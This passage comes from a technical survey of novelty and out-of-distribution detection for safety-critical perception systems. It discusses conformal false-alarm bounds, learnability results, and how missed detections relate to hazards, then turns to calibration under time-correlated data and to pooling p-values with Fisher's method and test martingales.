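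The experiments in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) show how little one can infer about missed detections from the false-alarm rate. Its test distinguished house numbers, small photographs of animals and vehicles, and ImageNet pictures with high accuracy, while keeping false alarms at 1% or less. But for a model trained on celebrity faces, the density scores of the animal and vehicle photographs matched those of the faces almost perfectly, so any threshold on those scores would flag both kinds of picture about equally often.

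### What a learner can guarantee from normal data

These failures leave open whether a better procedure could learn a reliable detector from normal data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this question using learning theory in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. Their learner receives a sample of normal data and chooses a detector from a given class. The detector's error is a weighted average of false alarms and missed detections (plus any mislabelling of normal inputs, if there are several classes of normal data). They call the problem learnable if, as the sample grows, the expected error approaches the lowest error that any detector in the given class could achieve, at a rate that holds for every pair of normal and novel distributions under consideration.

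If every pair of known and novel distributions is allowed, the problem is not learnable for any class containing at least two distinct detectors. The main obstacle is overlap, meaning inputs that both distributions can produce. The learner doesn't know how common novel inputs will be, so its detector has to be nearly the best possible for any proportion of them. That would require the same detector to accept the shared inputs in case novelty is very rare and flag them in case it is very common, which is impossible.

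Their next theorem rules out overlap and still finds that learning is impossible, under three conditions.

- For every input, some detector in the class flags it.
- Some detectors in the class accept infinitely many inputs.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that its detectors can divide into "accept" and "flag" in every possible way.

In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension makes learning possible, and neural networks of a fixed size usually have one. It isn't enough here because the training data contain no examples of novel inputs.

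Fang and colleagues also prove positive results. When normal and novel inputs do not overlap, a large enough neural network can learn to detect novelty if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically satisfy this condition, but a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has about 10^24,082 possible values, so the guarantee has no practical use. A more useful result is that far novelty, where a minimum distance separates normal from novel inputs, is learnable in a bounded space. They describe whether and when near novelty can be learned as an open question.

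Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that this pessimism comes partly from how learnability is defined. Fang and colleagues require uniform learning, in which one sample size is enough for every distribution considered. Garov and Chaudhuri also allow non-uniform learning, in which the learner collects data until it has enough, and the amount may depend on the distribution. They assume that normal and novel inputs do not overlap. The table gives their main results for inputs with two or more dimensions.

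| Further assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Impossible | Impossible |
| A known minimum distance τ between normal and novel inputs | Possible | Possible if the normal data lie in a region of known size |
| The normal or the novel density has a known limit on how abruptly it changes | Possible | Possible if the normal data lie in a region of known size |
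| The normal region is convex (it has no holes or dents) | Impossible | Impossible |
| The normal region is convex and the normal data have a density | Possible | Impossible |

The result in the first row is stronger than the earlier impossibility theorem because it holds for unlimited data and any class of detectors. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that if a fraction α of inputs are novel, every learning rule has an expected error of at least α(1 − α) in some case. When one input in ten is novel, this bound is 9%, while a detector that never raises an alarm has an error of 10%. Their proof uses detectors that each flag a single number between 0 and 1. If the novelty is always one unknown number, a learner cannot identify it from any amount of normal data. This example also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is sufficient when the class contains a perfect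 detector.

In the method behind the second row, the learner accepts every input within distance τ of a training example and flags everything else. By assumption, no novel input is that close to a normal one, so the detector never misses a novel input. False alarms become rarer as the training examples fill in the normal region. ICAD, by contrast, bounds false alarms using data, without any assumption about misses.

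A designer can combine the conformal false-alarm bound with an assumption about novel inputs. Suppose the nonconformity score is the distance to the nearest training example, and the designer has good reason to believe that novel inputs are always more than τ from normal ones. If the conformal threshold is below τ, every novel input will score above it, and the detector will have both a false-alarm bound and no misses. If the threshold is above τ, the designer needs more training data or a higher ε to lower it.

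τ is hard to justify because normal data contain no information about it. In the braking system, images at rain settings of 20 and 21, on either side of the boundary, may be almost identical, so there is probably no useful gap. High-dimensional inputs also need a lot of data. Suppose normal inputs fill a cube with sides of length 1, and distance means the largest difference in any coordinate. With τ = 0.1, each training example covers a cube at most 0.2 wide, so covering the whole unit cube takes at least 5 examples in one dimension and nearly 10 million in ten. Camera images have many thousands of dimensions, although the images that actually occur fill a small part of that space.

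Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work reasonably well in practice because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties like these. That is plausible, but they leave identifying the properties that matter to future work. For now, the theorems mostly help designers see which assumption about novelty they would have to defend in a safety argument.

### The probability of an undetected hazardous error

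Missed novelties matter when the component makes a dangerous error on them. For a single image, the probability that this happens without an alarm is a product of three factors:

P(novel) × P(dangerous error, given novel) × P(no alarm, given novel and dangerous error).

Suppose one image in 100 is novel, the distance estimate is dangerously wrong on 20% of novel images, and the detector misses 10% of those errors. Then the fraction of images with an undetected dangerous error is 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or about 14 images in an hour of driving at 20 images per second. A score that misses 90% of the dangerous errors raises the fraction to 0.0018, or about 130 images an hour. The random score at ε = 0.01 gives 143 an hour, and using no detector gives 144. All three detectors can have the same ε. The product does not include ε because ε bounds the probability of an alarm on normal images,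 and every factor concerns novel ones.

The last factor also differs from the overall miss rate on novel images. Suppose 200 of 1,000 novel images have dangerous errors, and the detector misses 100 of the 1,000. If all the misses fall among the 200, the last factor is 50%, and the car experiences 72 undetected errors an hour. If none do, there are no undetected errors. A test that counts only how many novel images raise alarms gives the same 10% miss rate in both cases.

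A small ε can even guarantee that the detector misses some dangerous errors on normal images. If the network is dangerously wrong on 3% of normal images and the detector flags at most 1% of normal images, at least 2% of normal images have dangerous errors that raise no alarm.

For a fixed score and calibration set, raising ε lowers the threshold or leaves it unchanged, so every input that triggered an alarm before still does, and misses cannot increase. But how much they decrease depends on where the novel scores lie, so without information about those scores, a higher ε gives no bound on misses. Going from ε = 0.01 to 0.05 raises detection from 37% to 64% for the two-standard-deviation shift in the earlier example, but only from 1% to 5% for the random score. If all the novel scores sit at the median of the normal scores, detection stays at zero until ε reaches about 0.5.

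### Comparing detectors at equal cost

A defender of conformal calibration can accept all this and still argue that the bound on false alarms is valuable. A detector can catch any proportion of novelties if it is allowed enough false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Conformal calibration sets the false-alarm rate, which lets the designer compare scores fairly and pick the one that misses the fewest novelties. The theorems also concern the worst possible novelty, and a good score may work well on the novelties that actually occur.

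Detectors with the same false-alarm rate can miss different shares of novel inputs. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) compares detectors with every threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, and averages the misses over six novel data sets. With CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, as the normal data, a score based on the classifier's confidence missed 80% of novel images, the energy score missed 74%, and the paper's own score, GEM, missed 57%. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) similarly compares conformal procedures by measuring detection on eight data sets while controlling the share of alarms that are false.

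But the results depend on the test data. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the energy score missed 33% of novel images at ε = 0.05 and GEM missed 37%. Morteza and Li prove that GEM matches an ideal density-based detector if the normal data follow a mixture of bell curves with the same shape, but this didn't make it the best choice on CIFAR-10. GEM missed more images even though its AUROC was higher, 93.2% against 91.9%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would tolerate, so the comparison should use the ε that the designer intends to deploy.

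Anyone claiming that a detector will work in operation therefore needs novel examples that resemble those the system will meet and that the designer did not use to choose the score. Li and colleagues show that success on some novel examples can fail to transfer to others. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It put bottles and cans in the "anything else" class, but failed on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) reports that, on a benchmark designed to be more realistic, existing detectors' performance quickly approached random guessing as the images became larger and more lifelike. Some of those detectors are now old, but the result is a good reason to distrust tests on easy images.

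Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's miss rate is below 1% takes at least 299 independent novel examples with no misses. Frames from one foggy drive are not independent, so a thousand of them don't count as a thousand examples. For a safety claim, the examples should be ones where the component makes a dangerous error, because the hazard product uses the miss rate on those cases.

Without such evidence, an absence of alarms is hard to interpret. Shihab and colleagues argue this about contamination tests, where "no evidence" can mean either that the benchmark is clean or that the test is weak. They first measured their tests' sensitivity on examples known to be clean or contaminated. These measurements predicted the shape of the detection curves on held-out data well, but the sample sizes calculated from them failed to give the intended detection rate in all nine cases that passed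 their validity checks. Predicted detection rates therefore need a direct test even when labelled examples of both kinds are available.

Researchers have begun to test runtime detectors for missed detections, for example by counting misses in simulated fog. Slow faults need separate tests if the threshold adapts to drift, because the detector may adapt to the fault as well. If a designer has recordings of enough past failures, calibrating on them can bound the miss rate for future failures of the same kind.

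## One fixed threshold on correlated data: theorems and simulations

Most of the rank proof still works when neighbouring inputs resemble each other. It fails at step 3, which relies on exchangeability to show that the new score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks.

Suppose a designer calibrates a detector on 15 drives of 1,000 frames each and sets the alarm threshold at ε = 0.01. Scores differ widely between drives but are almost the same within each drive. The detector then scores a frame from a new drive, which is equally likely to have any rank among the 16. With probability 1/16, the new drive scores highest. The p-value is then 1/15,001, because no calibration frame scores as high, and the detector raises an alarm. If any calibration drive scores higher, the p-value is at least 1,001/15,001, or 6.7%, and there is no alarm. The false-alarm probability is therefore 6.25%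 instead of the intended 1%.

These 15,001 scores are not exchangeable, because every calibration score has 999 near copies and the new score has none. The "plus one" in the p-value is also too small. It counts one new frame, but that frame represents a whole drive, which would count for 1,000.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2022) gives a general bound on how far the false-alarm probability can exceed ε. In the unweighted case, the excess is at most the average total variation distance between the original data and the data after the new input swaps places with a calibration input. The bound requires no assumption about how the inputs depend on each other, but it is nearly useless for video. A frame from the end of a braking manoeuvre looks out of place at the beginning, so the distance is close to 1. More useful bounds assume that dependence fades with time.

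### From prediction coverage to false alarms

These bounds come from research on prediction intervals, but they also apply to detectors with a fixed threshold. A conformal prediction interval contains every value whose score is at or below the threshold, so it misses the true value when that value's score is above the threshold. In ICAD, the same event is a false alarm. A coverage target of 90% corresponds to ε = 0.1, and if coverage falls to 88%, the false-alarm rate is 12%.

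However, forecasters often aim for 90% coverage and can tolerate a loss of two percentage points. In a detector with ε = 0.01, the same loss would triple the false-alarm rate.

### Dependence that fades with time

A series is stationary if stretches of the same length have the same distribution no matter when they begin. It is mixing if parts of the series that are far apart in time are nearly independent. The β-mixing coefficient, β(τ), measures the dependence between the inputs before and after a gap of τ steps. It is the total variation distance between their joint distribution and the one they would have if the two groups were independent. A series is β-mixing if β(τ) falls to zero as τ grows.

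Suppose a car moves between sun and shade, with a 1% chance of switching at each frame. At 20 frames per second, it switches every five seconds on average. If the score depends only on the current state and independent noise, β(τ) is at most ½ × 0.98^τ. This bound is 0.33 after one second and 0.009 after ten.

The mixing time measures how long dependence lasts. A Markov chain is a process whose next state depends only on the current one, and its mixing time is usually defined as the number of steps until its distribution is within 0.25 of its long-run distribution in total variation distance, whatever the starting state. In the sun-and-shade example, the mixing time is 35 frames, or just under two seconds.

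### Penalties of order the square root of mixing time over n

Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data*, proved that the ordinary split procedure still works for stationary β-mixing data, with a penalty of order √(mixing time/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Their proof divides the calibration series into blocks and keeps every other one, so that the remaining blocks are far enough apart to be nearly independent. It then applies a standard inequality for averages of independent quantities. The blocks are used only in the proof, so the detector does not change.

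In their main simulation, each value was λ times the previous value plus fresh random noise. A model predicted each value from the previous 11, with 1,000 points for training and 500 for calibration. The target coverage was 90%, or ε = 0.1. The figures below are converted from those in an earlier version of the paper, *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues, 2022).

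| λ | Coverage | Equivalent false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.99 | Above 89% | Below 11% |
| 0.999 | 81% | 19% |
| 0.9999 | 77% | 23% |

At λ = 0.999, values 500 steps apart still have a correlation of 0.61, so the calibration set covers only a small part of the series' range.

The good results up to 0.99 are weaker evidence for novelty detectors than they seem. The values were strongly correlated, but the procedure scored forecasting errors, and a good forecaster's errors are close to independent because the previous values already account for most of the correlation. A reconstruction error computed from a single image doesn't use previous images, so this correlation isn't removed. If a patch of wet road is hard to reconstruct in one image, it will probably be hard to reconstruct in the next.

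*Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data* (Zheng and Proutiere, 2024) gives a simpler bound for Markov chains, with a penalty of order √(mixing time × ln n/n). The chain can start outside its long-run distribution if it approaches that distribution fast enough. The paper's explicit formula gives a penalty of 52 percentage points for the sun-and-shade example with 2,040 calibration frames, as many as in the braking system. Reducing the penalty to one point would take about 13 million frames, or 180 hours of driving.

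### The switch coefficient

Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, suspected that square-root penalties were too pessimistic and tested this with a moving-average simulation. Each noise value was the sum of the latest t + 1 draws from a normal distribution, so neighbouring values shared t terms and values more than t steps apart shared none. The score was the noise's absolute value. Unlike forecasting errors, these scores were correlated, which makes the simulation closer to a novelty detector. Barber and Pananjady averaged a million trials for each setting, with a 90% coverage target. Coverage was on target for t = 0, where the scores are independent, and below target otherwise. The loss looked proportional to t/n, which is much smaller than √(t/n) when n is large.

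To explain this, they replaced the swap of two single inputs with a switch of two whole stretches. For a series of n + 1 inputs, choose a gap τ and a position k, and make two shortened series:

1. Delete τ inputs from the middle, keeping the last k inputs and everything before the gap. The newest input is still at the end.
2. Take the inputs after the first k + τ, and put the first k inputs after them. The k-th input is now at the end.

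With ten inputs, τ = 5 and k = 3, the first series contains inputs 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, and the second contains inputs 9, 10, 1, 2 and 3. Each series joins two stretches that were originally separated by a gap, and inputs within a stretch keep their neighbours. If k is too large for two stretches, both series are unbroken stretches of the same length, one ending at the newest input and the other at the k-th. The switch coefficient is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two series, averaged over all k from 1 to n + 1. It is zero for exchangeable data and at most 2β(τ) for stationary data.

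The switch repairs step 3 of the rank proof. If the coefficient is small, the newest score has nearly the same chance of being among the highest as a score from a random position in the series. Deleting τ scores can change a rank by at most τ places, which adds at most τ/(n + 1) to the probability. For a detector that scores one input at a time, this gives

false-alarm probability ≤ ε + τ/(n + 1) + switch coefficient for gap τ,

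and the designer can use whichever τ makes the right-hand side smallest. A larger gap weakens the dependence but deletes more scores. If the score uses the previous L inputs as well, the gap has to be L steps longer.

In the moving-average simulation, a gap of t steps removes all dependence, so the penalty is at most t/(n + 1). With t = 20, or one second of video, and 2,040 calibration frames, this is about one percentage point. The limit on the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to about 11% at ε = 0.1 and doubles from 1% to about 2% at ε = 0.01.

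The improvement over the square-root bound is also large in the sun-and-shade example.

| | Penalty with 2,040 frames | Frames needed for a penalty of one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and Proutiere | 52 percentage points | About 13 million (180 hours) |
| Barber and Pananjady | 11 percentage points | About 38,000 (half an hour) |

Part of the improvement comes from bounding a different quantity. The square-root proofs bound how far the calibration scores in one sample can be from their true distribution, and that error is of order 1/√n even for independent data. Barber and Pananjady bound only the marginal false-alarm probability, which is averaged over calibration samples, so thresholds that are too high partly offset those that are too low. The faster rate therefore doesn't mean that a detector calibrated on one sample will have a false-alarm rate within t/n of the target.

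Even the sharper penalty can be much larger than ε. *Doubly Robust Adaptive Conformal Inference for Causal Effects Under Temporal Dependence* (2026) evaluates it for a series of 2,000 values like the one in Oliveira and colleagues' simulation. The penalty is 3.3 percentage points at λ = 0.90, 6.2 at 0.95 and 23 at 0.99. Coverage in the paper's own simulations hardly changed as λ increased, but its method adapts over time, so those simulations don't isolate how a fixed threshold would perform.

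Barber and Pananjady also prove that no bound based only on these mixing coefficients could be much better. In their worst case, most series consist of independent scores, but a few rise steadily from a random starting point. In a rising series the newest score is almost always the highest, so the detector almost always raises a false alarm. If 5% of series are like this, the false-alarm probability at ε = 0.01 is nearly 6%. Individual scores have the same distribution in both kinds of series, so a histogram of them would not reveal the problem.

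### When the mixing assumption fails

Some series whose correlations fade quickly are not mixing. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series*, give an example in which each value is half the previous value plus the result of a coin toss, 0 or 1. The correlation halves at every step, but the binary digits of each value record all earlier tosses, so the present value determines the distant past exactly. The β-mixing and switch coefficients therefore equal 1 at every gap, so the bounds of Oliveira and colleagues and of Barber and Pananjady allow any false-alarm rate.

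Zhai and colleagues instead measure dependence by replacing one past random event, such as a single toss, and calculating how much this changes later scores. Their measure covers the coin-toss series and, in principle, series with very long memory. However, their guarantee requires a fitted model that approaches the true conditional quantiles or median as training data accumulate. This is a considerable restriction compared with a conformal bound that holds for any score, however bad.

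Camera images may have the same problem as the coin-toss series. A speck of dirt on the lens appears in every frame of a drive, so the first and last frames remain dependent however long the drive is. The threshold can still work, because Barber and Pananjady's bound uses the switch coefficient of the scores. When each score is computed from a single input, this coefficient is never larger than that of the inputs. The scores can be nearly independent even though the images are not if the speck doesn't affect the score, but if it raises the score, the dependence lasts as long as the drive.

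The mixing bounds also assume that calibration and operation belong to one stationary process. Oliveira and colleagues extend their theorem to changing conditions by adding the total variation distance between the new input's distribution and that of a randomly chosen calibration input. For a detector calibrated by day and used at night, this term would be close to 1. Zheng and Proutiere's result allows an unusual start, but the process must still settle into the same long-run distribution, which rules out a permanent change.

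The bounds also don't limit how false alarms cluster. Oliveira and colleagues prove a version for the proportion of errors over a long stretch of operation, but it also requires dependence to fade within that stretch. Conditions that last a whole drive violate this requirement.

### Sun glare and the number of drives

Suppose 5% of normal drives have sun glare throughout, and glare raises the nonconformity score above that of any ordinary frame. The designer collects calibration frames from 15 drives of equal length. The probability that none of the 15 has glare is 0.95^15, or about 46%. In that case the designer sets the threshold using only ordinary frames, and the detector raises an alarm on every frame of every glare drive. These are false alarms, because glare drives are part of the normal distribution.

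The table shows what happens at ε = 0.01 if each drive has many frames and scores within each of the two conditions follow the same distribution on every drive.

| Glare drives among the 15 | Probability | False-alarm rate on ordinary drives | False-alarm rate on glare drives | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 1% | 100% | 6% |
| One | 37% | 0% | 15% | 0.75% |
| Two or more | 17% | 0% | 7.5% or less | Below 0.4% |

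With one glare drive, a fifteenth of the calibration frames have glare. The highest-scoring 1% of all calibration frames are the top 15% of the glare frames, so the threshold falls within the glare scores. Averaged over all possible calibration sets, the false-alarm rate is about 3.1%, three times ε, so the marginal guarantee has failed. A designer who happens to record no glare gets a detector with a false-alarm rate of six times ε.

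Recording more frames on the same 15 drives would not help. A million frames would still have a 46% chance of containing no glare, because the weather is drawn once per drive. The designer needs 59 drives for a 95% chance of including at least one with glare. Mixing theory also implies that a higher frame rate would not help. If the drives are joined into one long series, dependence lasts for about one drive, so the penalty is roughly one drive's frames divided by all the frames, which is 1/15, or 6.7 percentage points, at any frame rate.

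A useful summary is the effective sample size, the number of independent frames that would estimate the share of scores above a given level equally well. Oliveira and colleagues name small effective samples as the situation in which the ordinary procedure performs badly. For D drives of f frames each, if r is the correlation between two frames of the same drive in whether they exceed the level, the effective sample size is

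D × f/(1 + (f − 1) × r).

With 15 drives, 1,000 frames per drive and r = 0.1, this is 149. With 10,000 frames per drive it is only 150, because it can't exceed D/r. In the glare example, r is 1 for a level between the ordinary and glare scores, so the 15 drives carry only as much information as 15 independent frames. If r is close to zero, more frames from the same drive do add information. A designer who doesn't know which conditions last for a whole drive can safely use the number of drives.

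Enough independent drives restore the bound, but the average false-alarm rate can still be low while the rate in one condition is high, as with light rain. If the designer takes 15,000 calibration frames from 15,000 separate drives, about 750 of them have glare, and the threshold is the 150th-highest score. The overall false-alarm rate is then 1%, but all the false alarms occur on the glare drives, where one frame in five raises an alarm. A detector that pools evidence from successive frames would react even more strongly to glare.

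### Spacing samples out

One remedy for correlated calibration data is to keep only every K-th frame. Zheng and Proutiere prove that, for a Markov chain, this reduces the penalty from order √(mixing time × ln n/n) to order mixing time/(n ln n), if K is of order mixing time × ln n. They tested it on a random walk around a ring of 20 states and on a series with λ = 0.9, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. Coverage came close to the target as n grew, with both the full and the spaced-out calibration sets. The spaced-out set gave higher coverage, which for a detector means fewer false alarms. When few samples remained, the threshold was too high and coverage was well above the target. Zheng and Proutiere propose a small adjustment to the level to correct this.

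Spacing frames out can greatly increase the amount of data needed. For the sun-and-shade example with 2,040 frames, their formula gives a spacing of about 280 frames, or 14 seconds. That leaves only seven frames, too few for any alarm at ε = 0.01. To keep the necessary 99, the designer would have to record about 57,000 frames, or 48 minutes of driving, and use one every 29 seconds.

With only 99 spaced frames, the guaranteed limit on the false-alarm rate would be about 1.1%, compared with 1.7% from Barber and Pananjady's bound using all 57,000 frames. But the threshold would be less reliable, because it would depend on the single highest of 99 scores. All 57,000 frames have an effective sample size of at least 576, so spacing discards more than 80% of the information. Spacing is therefore mainly useful to a designer who needs a provable bound on the marginal rate. Someone who wants a stable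 threshold from a fixed recording may do better to keep every frame.

Spacing also requires an estimate of how long dependence lasts, and a wrong estimate can make the spacing useless. In the glare example, frames taken 29 seconds apart on the same drive either all have glare or all lack it, so the chance of recording no glare stays at 46%.

### Taking one window per run

If conditions last for a whole drive, the designer can sample one frame, or one short window of frames, at a random moment in each drive. If the drives are independent draws from the same population, the sampled windows are too. The rank proof then applies exactly to a window from a random moment in a new drive, no matter how strongly the frames within a drive depend on each other.

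The minimum of 99 calibration examples for ε = 0.01, or 230 for 90% confidence, now applies to drives instead of frames. With only 15 drives, the detector never raises an alarm at that level. This reflects how little 15 drives can tell us about events that affect one drive in 20.

The designer can also keep every frame and count the new frame as a whole drive. With D calibration drives of f frames each, the p-value becomes (k + f) / (f × (D + 1)), where k is the number of calibration frames that score at least as high as the new frame. This is valid because a random frame from the new drive is equally likely to have any rank in the pool of all frames from the calibration drives and the new drive. At most f frames of the new drive, including the frame itself, score at least as high, so adding f gives a p-value no smaller than the one based on the true rank. The minimum number of drives is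 the same as with one window per drive, but the threshold no longer depends on which moments the designer picked.

Both methods depend on keeping whole drives together when dividing data between training and calibration. If the designer assigns frames at random, almost every calibration frame has a near copy in the training set, and the threshold will probably be too low, much as if it had been calibrated on the training images. Jiang, Barber and colleagues (2026), in *Leave a Window Out*, found a similar problem with the jackknife, which scores each point using a model trained on all the others. On a moving-average series with 200 points and a 90% coverage target, the jackknife's coverage fell far below the target as the number of dimensions grew, while the coverage of split conformal prediction stayed close to it. Leaving out a window of neighbouring points along with the scored one largely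 fixed the problem.

A guaranteed limit on the chance of a false alarm at a random moment still allows a false alarm on every drive. Limiting the chance of any false alarm during a drive requires calibrating on one score per drive, such as the drive's highest score.

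## Alarms that pool evidence over time: tests on data with no novelty

At ε = 0.01, a detector that judges each camera image separately raises more false alarms than a driver would tolerate. A smaller ε would make them rarer, but the detector would also miss moderate novelty. Suppose it starts to rain and ten images in a row get a p-value of 0.1 each. None would raise an alarm, even at ε = 0.05, but if the images are independent, the ten together are strong evidence that something has changed. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes detection from a single example as not robust and pools p-values instead, as Cai and Koutsoukos do in their driving detectors.

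A single alarm requires only that normal inputs rarely get small p-values. The standard ways of pooling p-values also require them to be independent. Researchers can test how much independence matters by running a pooled alarm on data with no novelty, where every alarm is false.

### Fisher's method

The statistician Ronald Fisher published the best-known pooling method in 1925. For m p-values, it computes

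T = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₘ).

If the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, each term has mean 2 and variance 4, and T follows a chi-square distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. The detector raises an alarm if T exceeds the 1 − α quantile of this distribution, where α is the false-alarm probability the designer tolerates for the whole batch. Ten p-values of 0.1 give T = 46.1, and ten independent normal images would produce a T at least that large with probability 0.0008. *CODiT* (2022), a detector for time series, pools p-values this way and relies on a lemma that assumes they are independent.

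The designer has to fix the batch size in advance. Recomputing T after every image and stopping at the first large value creates many chances for a false alarm, and α limits the probability of a false alarm only for a single test.

### Power martingales and Ville's inequality

Test martingales allow continuous checking. Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues (2012), in *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line*, explain them as a betting game. A player starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each p-value before seeing it, without ever risking bankruptcy. In the power martingale, which Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, each p-value multiplies the capital by

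κ × p^(κ−1),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. If p is uniform, this multiplier averages exactly 1, so the game is fair. With κ = 0.5 the multiplier is 0.5/√p, and the player gains whenever p is below 0.25. Here are five steps with κ = 0.5.

| Input | p-value | Multiplier | Capital afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.625 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 3.91 |
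| 4 | 0.09 | 1.67 | 6.51 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 3.54 | 23.0 |

Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often this happens by luck. In a fair game that starts with a capital of 1, the probability that the capital ever reaches C is at most 1/C. This is because a player who quits on reaching C still has an expected capital of at most 1, so the chance of leaving with C can't exceed 1/C. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the example of doubling one's money, where the chance of ever succeeding in a sequence of fair bets is at most one half.

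A detector that raises an alarm when the capital reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. In the example, it raises the alarm at the fifth input, although no single p-value was below 0.01. Fisher's method combines the same five p-values into a p-value of 0.003, which is stronger evidence than a capital of 23. The capital gives weaker evidence because its guarantee must hold even when the detector checks after every input.

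On uniform p-values, the average capital stays at 1 only because very large gains in a few runs offset the losses in the rest. With κ = 0.5, a typical run loses about 18% of its capital at each step. The best κ depends on how small the p-values of novel inputs are, so designers often use the simple mixture martingale, which averages the capital over all values of κ from 0 to 1.

Ville's bound is slightly loose, because the capital usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it. For one conformal test, *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) calculates that a threshold of 18.7 is enough for a 5% error rate, or 11.2 if monitoring stops after 200 inputs. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) notes that feeding the martingale independent uniform random numbers exactly simulates its behaviour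 on exchangeable data. Lower thresholds found in these ways detect more, but they remove the margin that might have kept the error rate within its limit despite a small violation of the assumptions.

A large capital is evidence against exchangeability, which is a broader hypothesis than "no input is novel". Fedorova and colleagues ran martingales on 9,298 images of handwritten digits from US postal codes. When they shuffled the images, the final capital was about 0.01. In the original order, the simple mixture martingale reached 20 billion. The images were the same both times, so only their order can explain the difference. (The original order put the data set's training images before its test images, and the two parts may have differed somewhat.)

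### Many p-values from one calibration set

ICAD ranks every new input against the same n calibration scores. If those scores happen to be low, all later p-values tend to be too small, even when the inputs are independent. With 99 calibration examples, a normal image has a 1/100 chance of outscoring them all. Once one has, the chance for the next normal image rises to 2/101, because the first result is evidence that the calibration scores are low.

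*Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (2023) proves that such p-values behave like draws from a Pólya urn. The urn starts with n + 1 balls, one for each possible p-value, and after each draw the ball goes back with a copy of itself. The second draw picks the copy with probability 1/(n + 2) and otherwise picks one of the original balls at random. The correlation between any two p-values, or between their logarithms, is therefore exactly 1/(n + 2), which Bates and colleagues also prove.

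With 2,040 calibration images this correlation is only 0.05%. But m p-values form m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair's correlation adds to the variance of T. The variance is 1 + (m − 1)/(n + 2) times the value assumed in Fisher's method, or roughly 1 + γ times, where γ = m/n is the number of new inputs per calibration example. If γ = 3, the variance is four times the assumed value and the standard deviation is twice the assumed value. A threshold meant to be 1.645 standard deviations above the mean is then only 0.82 standard deviations above it.

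Bates and colleagues prove that, as a result, a Fisher test with a nominal error rate of 5% has an actual rate of 20.5% at γ = 3, in the limit of large samples. As γ grows, the rate approaches 50%. These figures are averages over calibration sets, and at γ = 3, one set in ten gives an error rate of about 72% or more.

The problem is small for short windows. Pooling 100 independent images against the braking system's 2,040 calibration images gives a γ of about 0.05 and an error rate of about 5.4%. Reaching γ = 3 would require pooling five minutes of video.

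Bates and colleagues also give a correction. If c is the ordinary critical value from the chi-square distribution, the detector should raise an alarm only when

T ≥ 2m + √(1 + γ) × (c − 2m).

*Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) uses the same critical value with its terms arranged differently. The correction leaves the mean of T at 2m and increases only the critical value's distance above that mean. With 100 calibration examples, 300 new inputs and α = 0.05, the critical value rises from 658 to 716. The more obvious correction of dividing T by √(1 + γ) is far too conservative because it also shrinks the mean, so T would have to reach 1,316.

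The corrected test is valid only on average over calibration sets, and only approximately when m and n are small. At γ = 3, the corrected test still has an error rate above 14% for one calibration set in ten, according to the same formula that gives 72% for the uncorrected test. A designer who needs a guarantee for a single calibration set can apply Fisher's ordinary test to the adjusted, calibration-conditional p-values that Bates and colleagues developed. Once the calibration set is fixed, independent inputs have independent p-values, so the test is valid with the stated confidence.

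Sharing a calibration set also breaks the martingale's guarantee. For uniform p-values, −ln p averages 1. If a particular calibration set makes it average slightly more than 1 on normal inputs, the capital of a bet with κ just below 1 grows exponentially in the long run. The simple mixture includes such bets, so it eventually crosses any threshold on normal data. This happens with nearly half of all large calibration sets. With 2,040 calibration images, a set whose average is one standard deviation on the high side would produce a false alarm after roughly half an hour of video at 20 images a second, even if all the images were independent.

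### Letting the calibration set grow

*Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* justifies its martingale by stating that in-distribution inputs produce independent, uniform p-values. But the theorem that establishes independence applies to a different kind, online p-values, for which the calibration set grows during operation. Each input's score is added to the set after its p-value is computed, so the score of input t is compared with those of all t − 1 earlier inputs. Online p-values are independent and uniform if the data are exchangeable and the detector breaks ties at random.

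Angelopoulos and colleagues give a proof based on reordering. Rearranging the first t inputs can change the t-th p-value, because a different input may now come last, but it leaves all later p-values the same, because each later input is still compared with the same collection of earlier ones. The later p-values therefore carry no information about the order of the first t inputs, and exchangeability makes all those orders equally likely.

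In the example with 99 calibration scores, suppose again that the next image outscores them all. Its score is now added to the set, so the image after it has to beat that score too. The chance of this is 1/101, whatever happened before, compared with 2/101 when the set is fixed. The first result suggests that the original 99 scores are low and so easier to beat, but adding the new high score exactly offsets this.

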